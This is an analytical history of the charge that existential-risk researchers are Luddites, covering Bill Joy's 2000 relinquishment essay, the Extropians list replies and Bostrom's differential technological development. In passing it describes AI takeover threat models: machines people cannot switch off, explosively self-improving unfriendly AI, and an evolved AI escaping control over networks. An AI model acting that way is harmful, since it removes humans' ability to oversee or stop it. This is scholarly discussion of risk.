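# Existential-risk researchers as "Luddites" and "reactionaries": the charge, its grounds and the transhumanist replies

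## What the labels mean and whom they are applied to

Existential-risk research is the study of dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of it now concerns advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2000, critics have called people who do this research or campaign on it Luddites, enemies of progress and political reactionaries. The labels are odd, because several of the field's founders were transhumanists, who wanted to abolish ageing, enlarge the powers of the human mind and build superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some of the sharpest critics come from the same movement.

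### Existential risk, transhumanism and extropianism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

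The second half of the definition matters most for the charge of Luddism. Sudden extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster. Another, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a society of people with much greater abilities and much longer lives. A peaceful world that stayed at today's technical level forever would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, a judgement few opponents of technology would share.

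Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of the human condition. Max More, a British-born philosopher, wrote the first modern definition. His later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) traces the movement's history and quotes its collective FAQ, which describes transhumanism partly as the study of the "promises, and potential dangers" of such technologies. Bostrom produced the first version of that FAQ, with contributions from More and others. Transhumanists thus included concern about danger in their description of the movement before anyone accused them of abandoning the cause.

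Extropianism is More's own strand of transhumanism, which he and others founded in the late 1980s. "Extropy" is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, and the extropian principles include perpetual progress and opposition to "authoritarian social control". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), who knew several members, summed up the movement in *The Extropian Creed* as libertarian transhumanism and wrote that most extropians wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely. More gives a milder account, in which many and perhaps most transhumanists of the 1990s were broadly libertarian, and liberal democrats later became just as prominent. On either account, a proposal that governments should restrict research offended an extropian's belief in both technology and liberty.

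### The Extropians mailing list

More's organisation, the Extropy Institute, started an email discussion list in 1991. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More names Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the participants. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. In a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1999) was appalled to learn that nobody had archived its early years, which he called the work of "some of the most intelligent people on the planet". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) places him among the list's most influential voices of that period, along with More, the artist Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg.

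Being on the list did not make someone an extropian. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) says the list attracted people who liked futuristic ideas "but who were not necessarily joiners". In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded a rival organisation, the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to serve transhumanists of all political views and to avoid the reputation for cultishness that some critics had given the earlier groups.

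Yudkowsky's early aims were more radical. Goertzel's portrait of him in 2000 describes a plan for "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself smarter and smarter by rewriting its own code. It would then solve the problems that occupied other extropians, such as life extension and nanotechnology. According to Goertzel, discussions on Yudkowsky's email list led to the Singularity Institute, which was devoted to this project. Yudkowsky now campaigns to halt the kind of research his institute set out to do.

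Bostrom's academic career shows a gentler change. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its first major project, with European Union funding, was a study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that by about 2010 the researchers expected enhancement to matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg worked at the institute and admits that his history is not unbiased, but he describes a change in priorities, and nothing in his account suggests that the staff had turned against enhancement.

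More's own explanation for the wider shift was that the first transhumanists had to persuade people that radical technologies were possible at all. Once this was more widely accepted, the movement could attend to the dangers. He contrasted the risk-focused transhumanists with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who proposed in 2000 that researchers give up whole fields of dangerous work. The transhumanists, More wrote, still supported "strong yet cautious technological advancement" and thought that attempts to block it would only increase the risks. That description was fair in 2013 but no longer fits Yudkowsky.

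### The Luddites and their name

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817. Binfield (2004), who edited their writings, explains that employers were using new machines and cheaper, unapprenticed workers to cut wages and make inferior goods, when war had closed foreign markets and food was expensive. The workers signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who almost certainly never existed. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, the government sent troops, and courts hanged several of the men.

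Historians disagree about how far the Luddites opposed machines as such, though most now think they objected to particular uses. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, describes a raid on a hosier's house at Bulwell, near Nottingham, in November 1811. The attackers destroyed every wide frame, the type that let employers replace men with cheaper labour, and left the standard frames alone. But Griffin finds broader grievances against machinery in Lancashire, and Binfield notes that Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels against the Future* (1995) interprets the whole movement as resistance to technology. Sale's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the choice of targets at Bulwell, at least for the Midlands.

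The Luddites' politics are also disputed. The historian E. P. Thompson saw in Luddism the beginnings of a working-class movement. Research by Richard Jones, as reported by the University of Cambridge (2012), found instead that the Luddites were at most a few thousand privileged craftsmen, in an industry of a million, defending trades that apprenticeship laws had long protected. Gyges, in *Against the Luddites*, goes much further and calls the movement a reactionary defence of guild privilege and male supremacy. Much of the evidence Gyges gives of violence against women concerns Scottish spinners and weavers, some of it from decades later, so it better supports a claim about the skilled textile trades than one about Luddites. Goedecke, in *Blood in the datacenter*, accepts that the Luddites were something of an elite and excluded women, but adds that they had broad support outside that elite.

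According to the Wordorigins entry *Luddite* (2025), the word referred only to the machine-breakers for more than a century, until writers in the late 1940s began to use it for anyone who objected to new technology. A *Houston Chronicle* columnist in 1947, for example, denied wanting "a Luddite attitude" towards atomic energy and then asked for more regard for its social consequences. People who warn about AI have since made much the same disclaimer.

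"Luddite" is now both an insult and a name that some people choose for themselves. NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) quotes David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". It also describes student clubs and activists who have adopted the name with pride. They object to what technology companies do to workers and users, which brings them closer to the Luddites of 1811 than most existential-risk researchers are. The frame-breaking subsided for a time when a public meeting in Nottingham resolved in March 1811 to restore the old piece rates, but no wage settlement could resolve a fear of extinction.

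### Four different charges

Critics often combine several accusations. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that one sceptic described Bostrom and others as neo-Luddites with a new religion meant to "preserve the establishment". The same sceptic accused advocates of safe AI of offering a "totalitarian solution" to a practically non-existent risk, and of stopping "anyone they do not like" from developing the technology. The survey is too quick to dismiss most of this as attacks on character, because the passage contains separate claims that evidence could settle. People who want to stop only their rivals from building AI may be seeking power, but they can hardly be neo-Luddites, who oppose the technology itself.

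The first charge is hostility to technology in general. To support it, a critic would need to show that someone opposes many unrelated technologies or prefers a life with far less technology of any kind. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* describes one such group, anarcho-primitivists, who want to return to small nomadic communities. Opposition to one technology falls well short of this. The same survey describes the Horse Association of America, which lobbied hard against tractors in the 1920s, but that is not evidence that its members disliked unrelated technologies such as the telephone. A record of support for life extension or cognitive enhancement counts directly against the charge.

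The second charge is that the researchers slow progress in effect, whatever they intend. Supporting it would take laws, funding decisions or abandoned projects that can be traced to their work, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. That estimate is difficult to make and might show that their work sped progress up. According to Sandberg's history, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference on AI, where participants also received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Such a meeting may have made AI developers more careful, or it may have drawn attention and recruits to the effort to build AI.

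The charge is more serious for AI than for most technologies if, as Yudkowsky once thought, a smarter machine is the fastest way to cure ageing and solve many other problems, because anyone who delays the machine also delays those solutions. The accused can also admit that they slowed AI and still argue that they were right to do so.

The third charge, political reaction, covers serving elites, defending hierarchy and supporting authoritarian control, though a person can do one of these without the others. A critic should be able to say who would gain power under a proposal, what the state could do to people who disobeyed, and what the proposer believes about equality and democracy. Such critics can cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which he wrote that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. This implies that outsiders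 may sometimes override a government.

That is not necessarily reactionary. More observed that liberal democrats were the only transhumanists likely to favour world government, and few people would call them reactionaries for it. To a committed extropian, almost any effective ban on research will look authoritarian. By contrast, critics on the left such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, extropianism and five related outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL and object to the politics of the whole group. Scholars also use milder terms. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* examines libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future, and its themes include the wish to preserve intelligence and civilisation from existential risk. That wish is conservative in the everyday sense, but it does not imply a particular view of who should govern.

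**Charge 4** is of personal or intellectual ties to neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement associated with Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Endorsement of its doctrines would be strong evidence, and money, collaboration or borrowed arguments would be weaker evidence. A shared forum proves very little. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, for example, reproduces a list of notable members that includes WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange and AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and no one could infer either man's politics from his membership. Even a proven tie would not help settle charge 1, because an opponent of democracy may want technology to advance as fast as possible.

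### The people who receive the labels

The charges are also made against people who have asked for very different things. Academics such as Bostrom and Sandberg analyse risks and compare policies. In 2002, Bostrom described how a superintelligence might kill everyone by turning the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. Describing that risk does not amount to asking for a ban on building a superintelligence, so critics of such work have to look at what else the author recommends.

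Campaigners for a halt, such as Yudkowsky, openly want to stop a technology, so charge 2 describes their aim, at least for AI. Whether charge 1 also applies to them is a separate question. Dates matter too, because between 2000 and the 2020s Yudkowsky reversed his view on whether to build a self-improving AI right away.

The labels are also applied to public figures who merely voiced concern. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists several from the mid-2010s. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with such risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. An open letter from the same institute called research on robust and beneficial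 AI important and timely. None of this was a demand that anyone stop developing AI, and Musk went on developing it himself, which led other critics to accuse him of using the warnings to win the race.

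## 2000 and 2001: Bill Joy's call to give up technologies, and the extropian reply

Bill Joy was chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, could drive humanity extinct. He went further than the public figures of the 2010s by proposing "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies and so limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Within days of the issue reaching the shops, a member of the Extropians list called the article Luddite.

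### Joy's argument

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and he gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described a future in which machines could do everything better than people. People might let the machines make all the decisions and come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's labour. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

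Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and Kaczynski himself "clearly a Luddite", but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it. Joy found a similar forecast in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected that in a completely free market robots would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec was enthusiastic about robots, so hatred of machines can't explain his prediction.

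Joy feared these three fields mainly because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a self-replicating robot, engineered microbe or molecular machine can spread out of control. Joy knew the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a service. In the physical world, it might mean an engineered plague or "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' nickname for tiny replicators that destroy the living world.

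Joy also thought that individuals and small groups could use the new technologies to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", because they would need no large facilities or rare materials. By contrast, building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible, and had no commercial reason to publicise the dangers. On the overall risk, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

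Joy then ruled out the alternatives to relinquishment. He argued that fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and that the emigrants might take the danger with them. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, had proposed a protective shield of molecular machines that would act like an immune system for the planet. Joy replied that it could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the life it was supposed to protect. He thought that defences against robots and engineered organisms would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice.

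This reasoning by elimination works only if relinquishment passes the test that the other options failed, but Joy examined relinquishment less severely. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that the new fields would be harder to police because they were mostly commercial. Inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, people would resist the loss of privacy, and scientists would need the courage to report wrongdoing. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, a *Washington Post* report, Joel Garreau (2000) asked Joy how he personally would stop the progression. Joy talked about Sun's struggle to be "an ethical innovator" and then said, "I'm trailing off here."

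After describing his career in computing, Joy wrote that it should be clear he was not a Luddite. He credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life and welcomed rice with built-in vitamin A, provided that its developers took proper care. These views are good evidence that he was not hostile to technology in general. But the three fields he wanted to restrict overlapped heavily with medicine, farming and computing. Near the end of the essay, he asked people to find outlets for their creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth" and questioned whether near immortality was the best utopia to pursue. Extropians had made perpetual progress a principle and longer life a goal, so they had reason to read the essay as more than a safety proposal.

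### "Luddites are everywhere!"

On 13 March, Clark's *Luddites are everywhere!* (2000) opened the best-known Extropians list discussion of Joy's article. Clark found the content "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was saddened that it came from the heart of Silicon Valley. He also wrote that Joy sympathised with Kaczynski's ideas, though Joy had endorsed only the reasoning in one passage by Kaczynski.

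The programmer Hal Finney wrote the most detailed criticism in the thread. He called the essay a one-sided polemic that hardly mentioned what technology could offer. In reply to Joy's fears about robots, he cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that a less productive party can still gain by specialising and trading with a more productive one. He also thought that defenders with comparable technology could probably defeat gray goo. Finney complained that Joy had ignored both the poor people who would suffer and die if economic growth stopped and the dangers of universal monitoring.

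The complaint about the poor was justified. The complaint about monitoring was only partly justified, because Joy had acknowledged the loss of privacy and freedom, though he said little about how a government might abuse such a system. Comparative advantage is less reassuring than Finney suggested. Both sides can gain from trade, but a person's wage may still not cover food and land when robots compete for the same resources, as Moravec feared.

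Finney also drew a lesson from the "Y2K" computer bug, which had not caused the disasters that he and many others had feared a few months earlier. The stakes had been high but the odds of catastrophe were low, and he thought Joy was paying attention only to the stakes. In a later, much harsher message, Finney wrote that Joy wanted a surveillance state larger than any in history, that his policy would kill far more people than Kaczynski had, and that the two men were "not so different, after all". Joy had proposed inspections, treaties and a code of ethics, while Kaczynski had mailed bombs to people, so the comparison holds only if one accepts Finney's forecast of the deaths and ignores the difference in method.

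The economist Robin Hanson saw nothing scandalous in agreeing with Kaczynski on a point, since a person who does evil things need not be wrong about everything. He objected that Joy had written a sermon. Hanson thought its central intuition was that robotic descendants would not really be our children, and he compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disapproves of his grandson's generation. That answers Joy's worry about people gradually and voluntarily becoming more machine-like, but not his fear of an engineered plague that would leave no descendants.

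A poster in a related thread made a distinction that Hanson had passed over. Extropians would oppose gray goo or a biotechnological accident that killed everyone, the poster wrote, but they accepted that humanity might change greatly and even become nonbiological. Some went further. Moravec, for example, regarded robots as "mind children" and would not mind if they replaced humanity. Some people on the list therefore did not consider the end of the human species a loss, provided that worthy successors took over.

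Other members took Joy seriously. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, had expected another shallow *Wired* article but found Joy's "very thoughtful". A member signing as Zero Powers claimed to be as much in favour of far-out technology as anybody on the list, but shared Joy's concern. He had little confidence in Drexler's shields and noted that Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil all acknowledged the dangers. To him, Kurzweil seemed to be offering a coin toss between immortality with unlimited wealth and the sterilisation of the planet, and he wanted more convincing before voting to flip the coin.

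Robert Bradbury answered him that people would die during any delay. He thought that hunger alone killed as many people as a full Boeing 747 crashing into a mountain every hour. He also thought Kurzweil was a pessimist and put humanity's chances of survival closer to 80 to 90 percent, so even his case for going ahead left a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction. He worried most about self-evolving AIs with no moral code. Ken Clements, another member, called Joy's essay a likely "watershed event" because the public would learn from it that these technologies were real. But he thought nobody could hold them back, since self-organising AI would start somewhere whether people intended it or not.

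*Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) expressed disappointment that most of the 85 responses printed in the magazine's July issue were favourable to Joy's essay, having expected readers to attack it "as we have done here". It predicted that interest groups of every kind would learn to express their demands in the language of relinquishment. The following spring, Joy released JXTA, a system for building programs that run across networks of computers. Finney (2001) mocked him again in *Relinquish JXTA*, remarking that he could see "no facilities to support relinquishment". The joke somewhat weakens the thread's title, because someone who keeps releasing software is unlikely to be an enemy of technology.

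### Max More's reply

More had not yet read the essay when the thread began, but he offered to send members' questions to Joy through a private *Wired* mailing list that both men belonged to. His full answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May. Eleven days later, More sent it to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) and named Kurzweil and Natasha Vita-More among those who had joined the rebuttal.

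More began by scolding Joy for frightening a nervous public without showing any sign of having read the people who had spent years on these problems. This was unfair, as Joy had discussed books by Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at some length. More also got the hotel bar story wrong, writing that Kurzweil was talking to Moravec when Joy had named Searle.

The first of More's two main objections was that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them enormous material and medical benefits, as well as military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so they could hardly stop every company and hidden group from doing research. Forcing people to comply would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He left it to a separate response to argue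 that relinquishment would produce authoritarian control and still fail. Others were already arguing this. *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), a post to the list, quotes a critic who thought that bans on research would take a global police state "even to fail plausibly".

More thought partial restraint would be worse than none, because careful people would stop while those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" would continue. He compared it to unilateral disarmament and argued that open societies should instead speed up their research, so that they would have defences before anyone attacked them. This follows only if new knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Joy had argued the opposite for nanotechnology, where he thought destructive uses were far easier to create than constructive ones, and More did not answer that point directly. The nuclear example also supports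 More's case less clearly than he suggested. Nuclear weapons did spread, but to fewer than ten states, which suggests that incomplete restraint can be useful when a technology is hard to build.

More considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he conceded that extropians must continue to address the threat of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". He proposed preparing defences against rogue AIs and absorbing computers into human bodies and organisations as quickly as possible, so that people and machines would never become opposing sides. Kurzweil had forecast a gradual merger of this kind. But such a merger protects people only if they can improve themselves about as fast as the machines do, and they could not keep up with an AI that evolved explosively.

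More's second objection was that relinquishment was unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to the wager of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring eternal happiness, while disbelief risks eternal damnation. Likewise, relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction. More accused both men of choosing assumptions that favored their conclusions. He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero and expected a partial version to make disaster more likely. He also thought relinquishment would do huge harm to people regaining their sight or hearing through implants and to billions of others who might die of curable diseases.

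The comparison with Pascal's wager is fair in one respect, because Joy listed the benefits of the new technologies but never weighed them against the risk. It is less fair about probability. The wager is meant to work even when the chance that God exists is very small, because the reward is infinite, but Joy cited a risk of at least 30 percent.

More replied to Joy's warning of extinction that human beings were already dying out one by one, in a "serial extinction" that people call ageing and death. People were so used to this, he argued, that crowds would protest against genetically modified crops but never march for anti-ageing research. On this view, holding back the technologies Joy feared would be a form of complicity in death.

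The phrase vividly reminds readers that delay kills people too, but it leaves out a difference that should matter to a transhumanist. When individuals die of old age, others survive to look for a cure and benefit from it, whereas extinction would end the search. The two kinds of loss have to be compared, and transhumanists soon tried to do so. More turned his side of the argument into a general rule, the proactionary principle, and others calculated the losses from delay.

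Finally, More argued that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He thought that Joy valued safety, stability and caution above all, while he valued challenge, the drive to overcome human limits, and relief from humanity's ancient ills. He quoted Friedrich Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome, whereas cautious people ask how man may be preserved.

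Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly supports More's position, since it counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. But extinction would also prevent humanity from overcoming its limits. Valuing more than survival may justify some risk for the sake of progress, and how much depends on the probabilities that More and Joy disputed. More also wanted to address the danger. He proposed using new technology to refine human emotions and make people less destructive, and ended by urging humanity to check its flight equipment before take-off.

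### Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment

Kurzweil had first made Joy worry, and his views were closer to Joy's than More's press release implied. In *Promise and Peril*, published in October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and often defended him in debates against people who thought the technologies impossible. He objected only to Joy's remedy, and any disagreement was about how broad a field of research people could and should give up.

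Kurzweil distinguished three levels of giving up technology. He thought renouncing all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor feasible. He also thought it untenable to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because many separate projects were pursuing it as part of a general trend towards smaller components. A ban, he argued, would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists with the expertise. In support, he quoted Kaczynski's argument that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, and agreed that the two are entangled. Nobody on the list seems to have called Kurzweil a Luddite for this position.

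Kurzweil favoured giving up technology at a "fine-grained" level, with researchers abandoning particular dangerous designs but keeping the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, was proposing that nanotechnologists should not build physical machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would ban self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle designed a "broadcast architecture" in which a machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could stop unwanted copying.

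Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. The surveillance was close to the monitoring that Finney had attacked Joy for proposing. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose letter *Wired* printed next to Kurzweil's, liked the idea of granularity but warned against any relinquishment that would need "nonrelinquished enforcement", in which the enforcers keep the forbidden technology for themselves.

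Kurzweil used computer viruses as a test case, since they copy themselves and had once raised fears for the whole network. He estimated that defences had kept the harm to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill. Perhaps they would, but programmers improved their defences by studying viruses that had already spread, and people cannot learn this way from a replicator that destroys them the first time.

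Kurzweil's rules were also incomplete for AI. An inspector can check whether a molecular machine carries its own blueprint, but he named no comparable feature that would show whether an intelligent machine will stay friendly.

### Yudkowsky and Leitl on whether to wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky then sided with More against giving up the technologies. In August 2000 he described the Turning Point Project, a campaign against genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, as the first antitechnology organisation aimed at the Singularity, the expected leap to greater-than-human intelligence, and called its members "Luddites". In February 2001, when someone suggested that Joy had lost his mind, Yudkowsky replied that the threats were "more or less real" and only the remedies "unworkable". He thought Joy was in a state of "future panic".

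Eugen Leitl, a list member with no dislike of technology, was more willing to restrain it. In October 2000 he argued that a few easily identified technologies could let one person's decision cause a global disaster, and that society should restrain them during a dangerous period. He admitted that dealing with people who refused to comply would be oppressive and even violent, but he also called it responsible. He added that heavy enforcement would soon do more harm than good, and that nobody should regulate AI until it approached a threatening level. He wanted progress to continue "as long as it doesn't end us all". His position was far from Luddism, but an extropian could fairly object to the coercion.

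Leitl and Yudkowsky argued directly on 30 April 2001. Leitl wrote that attempting to build a superhuman AI was a "monumentally bad idea" if he saw a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. He thought Joy was "right on the money" and asked his opponents to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky answered that nobody could eliminate existential risk, so the aim should be to minimise it. He argued that an "emotional intolerance" of such risks led people to prefer a tiny chance of complete safety to a moderate risk, even when trying for complete safety would probably leave them in greater danger.

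His example compares two policies. The first has a 1 percent chance of removing the risk entirely and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk, for a total risk of 59.4 percent. The second is certain to leave a 20 percent risk. Anyone who wants to avoid extinction should choose the second, which is about a third as dangerous. Yudkowsky thought Joy would choose the first, because Joy treated a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as identical disasters.

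The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky chose the numbers to illustrate a mistake and did not derive them from evidence. If a successful ban removes all the danger, a ban is safer than going ahead whenever (1 − *p*) × *f* is smaller than *r*, where *p* is the chance that the ban works, *f* is the risk if it fails and *r* is the risk of going ahead. With Yudkowsky's values for *f* and *r*, the ban would need a better than two-in-three chance of working. Changing any one of his three inputs far enough reverses the answer, as the table shows. The table also includes a more extreme version of the example, from his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, and its last three rows are invented variations on the email.

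| Case | Chance the ban works | Risk if it fails | Total risk with a ban | Risk of going ahead | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's email | 1% | 60% | 59.4% | 20% | Go ahead |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 20% | Go ahead |
| Ban likelier to work | 70% | 60% | 18% | 20% | Ban |
| Failed ban less harmful | 1% | 15% | 14.85% | 20% | Ban |
| AI more dangerous | 1% | 60% | 59.4% | 80% | Ban |

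The example also doesn't quite fit Leitl's proposal, which was for a delay. A delay can be worthwhile without removing all the risk if people use the time to make themselves safer. Yudkowsky recognised that the real issue was whether slowing down would reduce the danger, and he challenged Leitl to explain why it would.

Leitl did so the next day. He argued that computer hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so the world was building up a large store of unused computing power. Someone might breed an AI by artificial evolution, release it into the network and lose control very quickly. Uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, would take much longer to develop. For Leitl, being "ready" meant reducing humanity's vulnerability first, ideally by giving people time to become as capable as the machines. Anders Sandberg objected that Leitl was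 assuming a sudden jump in software, and Leitl admitted that he was.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky gave his own reasons for expecting delay to backfire and set out a design for "Friendly AI", an AI that would remain benevolent as it improved itself. He wanted it to come before nanotechnology, because a trustworthy AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would help them build a safe AI. He also expected cheaper computing power to make AI easier to build but not easier to keep friendly, so the longer careful researchers waited, the less skill a careless group would need. If governments banned the work, he thought, the leading project would probably belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about safety.

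Like More, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that humanity could agree to stop. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that a humanity so united could more easily end world hunger. As a trial run, he suggested getting the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also opposed regulation. He expected politicians to demand unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he considered such rules useless. He argued that no court could verify that a program was really friendly, while inspectors could check compliance with Foresight's rules for replicators far more easily. He instead proposed "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up, as the Singularity Institute was trying to do with Friendly AI.

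The case for speed depends heavily on Yudkowsky's estimate that safety would be a small part of the job. He predicted that even a project racing to build a self-improving AI would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on everything else, so a careful team would be only a little slower than a careless one. If making an AI safe takes longer than making it powerful, the careless team finishes first, and a faster race only makes the disaster happen sooner. Yudkowsky had lost his optimism about this long before he began campaigning for a halt.

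## 2002 to 2005: How to weigh delay against danger

Twelve days after Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about whether to wait, Bostrom sent the Extropians list a draft of *Existential Risks*. In the finished paper he explained why some dangers need special treatment and proposed a policy between a ban and a race. He then calculated how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. In 2004 More published the first version of his proactionary principle.

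### When the first mistake is the last

People have learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, changing their habits or laws after some people came to harm. Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger, act before seeing any example of it, and accept the moral and economic costs. He also expected markets to provide too little protection, since everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they helped pay for it.

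A weakness of acting on foresight is that people may fear something that cannot happen. Before the first atomic test, some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, because people can only base a decision on the best estimate available at the time. He called this the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should restrain a possibly harmful activity before anyone proves the harm. He warned that stronger versions of the rule could easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

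The science writer Ronald Bailey, in *For Enhancing People*, seems to take the opposite view, that "humanity advances by trial and error". He expects treatments for ageing and other enhancements to arrive gradually, with many chances to correct mistakes. He is probably right about these, since a bad memory pill harms the people who take it and everyone else can learn from what happened to them. His argument does not apply to a machine or microbe that could kill everyone the first time it goes wrong.

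### Differential technological development

Like More, Bostrom doubted that a ban could stop a profitable technology, at least one that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal.

Bostrom thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, defences against hostile nanotechnology should be in place before many groups can make the weapons, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons. Yudkowsky's "selective support" also involved choosing what should come first,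 but Bostrom added the deliberate slowing of dangerous technologies.

The policy depends on correctly sorting technologies into those to hurry and those to slow, and Bostrom put superintelligence among those to hurry. He argued that it could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences, and that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway. He also saw a strong case for pursuing information technology, surveillance and the enhancement of human intelligence "as vigorously as possible". These are hardly the priorities of a Luddite, although an extropian might have objected to the surveillance, as critics did when Bostrom later wrote about global policing. But the same policy would call for slowing superintelligence if it turned out to be the greatest danger.

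### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

One of the catastrophes in Bostrom's paper is a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stops technological progress for good. Because his definition counted permanent stagnation as a disaster, he wrote that people should not blame technology for existential risk. Without technology, he argued, the chance of avoiding such a disaster was "nil".

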